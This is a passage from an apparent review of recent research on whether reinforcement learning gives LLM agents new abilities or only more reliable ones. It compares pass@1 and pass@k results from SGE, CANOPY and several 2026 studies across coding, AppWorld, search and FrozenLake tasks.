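*Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar limit in agents but attributes it to poor exploration. A completion reward can reinforce only solutions the agent happens to find, and sampling more random actions often gives trivial variations. In one phone task, the agent had to open a menu to change a file's extension, but ordinary sampling produced taps at slightly different points on the same wrong part of the screen.

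The SGE method has the agent write a short strategy before each action. It samples the strategy with more randomness than the action, so that the agent tries different approaches across attempts. During training, the agent also sees some of its earlier strategies for the same task, and has to either criticise a failed one and propose something different or build on a successful one.

The untrained model solved 69% of the coding problems used for training at least once in 2,048 attempts. On the same problems, the agent trained with ordinary GRPO reached a pass@1 of 64%, and the SGE agent reached 73%. The SGE agent must therefore have solved at least 4% of the problems, or about 24, that the untrained model never solved. This is strong evidence that training added abilities on these problems, though the agent had practised them repeatedly. In the phone environment and AppWorld, SGE's pass@1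 stayed below the share of tasks that the untrained model solved at least once in many attempts. SGE exceeded that share only when it was also given many attempts.

SGE also did better than GRPO on new tasks. On unseen coding problems, pass@1 was 13.5% before training, 22.0% after GRPO and 29.2% after SGE. On unseen easy AppWorld tasks, the corresponding figures were 47.8%, 49.3% and 66.6%. These single-attempt scores show that the training generalised, but not whether it made any new task solvable.

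### CANOPY's comparison with four attempts

Pu and colleagues argue that training gave their AppWorld agent, CANOPY, "capability resampling cannot reach". CANOPY completed 86.9% of the normal test tasks in a single attempt, while the untrained model completed only 58.9% at least once in four attempts. On the challenge set, which includes new apps, the figures were 67.6% and 37.7%.

The gain in reliability is large even on stricter comparisons. CANOPY's four-run average of 83.2% is well above 58.9%, and it completed 93.5% of normal tasks when given four attempts at each.

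But four attempts are too few to find the limit of what the untrained model can do. A model that succeeds at a task 5% of the time will fail all four attempts 81% of the time, but will almost certainly succeed at least once in a hundred. Many of the tasks that the untrained model failed four times could be of this kind. Yue and colleagues' argument is about many more attempts than four, so CANOPY's result doesn't contradict it.

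Groups in which every attempt failed disappeared early in CANOPY's training, so a lightly trained model could already complete nearly every training task occasionally. This is a reason to expect that the untrained model could solve many of the tasks given enough attempts. The missing test would give it 256 attempts at each of the 168 normal test tasks. That would take about 43,000 rollouts, a sixth of the number used to train the agent.

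### Tests with 64 and 128 attempts

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and a 0-or-1 reward on 200 questions that require searching. They trained another copy by supervised fine-tuning on expert solutions to the same questions. They then tested both copies and the original model on 100 new questions of each kind, with 64 attempts at each question. In "bridge" questions, the agent needs the result of one search to write the next. For example, it must identify a film's director before it can look up the director's nationality.

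The GRPO agent solved 81 bridge questions at least once, the untrained model 77 and the fine-tuned model 73. The GRPO agent's pass@1 was slightly lower than the untrained model's (33.5% compared with 36.3%), so its advantage appeared only with more attempts, which is the reverse of the pattern in mathematics. The GRPO agent also varied its searches more, averaging 45.5 different query sequences per question, compared with 40.1 for the untrained model and 14.7 for the fine-tuned one.

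The evidence that training adds abilities is weak, however. The GRPO agent solved five bridge questions that the untrained model missed, and missed one that the untrained model solved. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a fifth of the time. On mathematics problems, which were not part of training, the agent gained three and lost three. The untrained model may also be able to solve some of the questions it missed, because a model that solves a question 1% of the time has about an even chance of failing it 64 times in a row. The GRPO agent differs more clearly from the supervised fine-tuned model, solving nine bridge questions that the fine-tuned model missed and missing only one that the fine-tuned model solved.

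In November 2026, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, extended the comparison to 128 attempts. Their trained agents stayed ahead of the untrained models in programming, tool use, database queries and FrozenLake, on new tasks of the kinds they had practised. But the advantage depended on the number of turns. The table gives pass@8 for Qwen3-4B before and after GRPO:

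| Environment | All turns allowed | A quarter of the turns |
|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 61.6 → 72.4 | 30.3 → 28.7 |
| Programming | 48.3 → 59.0 | 34.0 → 29.2 |
| Tool use | 26.4 → 30.2 | 3.0 → 2.5 |
| Database queries | 33.5 → 46.0 | 23.1 → 23.1 |

Training seems to have made the agent better at recovering from mistakes. From the same position in FrozenLake, the trained agent chose a better next move than the untrained model in only 42.8% of cases, but this rose to 65.7% after the researchers inserted a bad move. Recovering from a mistake uses up turns, so the turn limit may also help explain why pass@8 in FrozenLake rose here and fell for Chen, Zhu and colleagues. Zhu and colleagues allowed up to 70 turns, while *RAGEN*'s own experiments stopped after five. The models and group sizes also differed.

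The difference between a new ability and greater reliability becomes less clear over many turns. Suppose a task needs 20 good actions in a row. A model that gets each one right 70% of the time will finish about once in 1,250 attempts, so 128 attempts will usually all fail. If training raises the success rate per action to 90%, the agent will finish about one attempt in eight. Judged by pass@128, it would seem to have gained a new ability, although every action was already likely before training. Zhu and colleagues propose a similar explanation, because the untrained model assigned fairly high probability to the trained agent's individual actions but very low probability to its complete rollouts.

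### How much depends on the reward?

Several of these experiments kept a reward for success and changed the result by other means. SGE changed how the agent explored, and Zhang, Makhija and colleagues changed its starting point. Zhu and colleagues varied the turn limit during training. This raised pass@8 in FrozenLake from 28.7% to 37.6% when the agent had a quarter of the turns, and left the full-length score about the same.

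In single-turn reasoning, the outcome also depends on the starting model and the training problems. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning raised pass@1 and lowered pass@32, but raised both when applied directly to the pretrained model. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), training on problems near the limit of what the model could solve raised pass@256 more consistently than ordinary training did.

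Pu and colleagues found that CANOPY's large groups, KL penalty and hard tasks each mattered more than its choice of reward, but they compared these variants by average single-attempt success. The penalty might preserve variety, and larger groups might catch rare solutions. Running each variant at least 64 times on every test task would show which ones increased the range of tasks the agent can complete and which only made it more consistent.

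Chen, Zhu and colleagues kept the coordinates in the observations and added a reward for describing the current state and predicting the next one. Across four models and three environments, this denser reward raised pass@8 in five cases and lowered it in seven. In Sudoku it reduced pass@8 to below 1% for every model, including two that had exceeded 70% without it.
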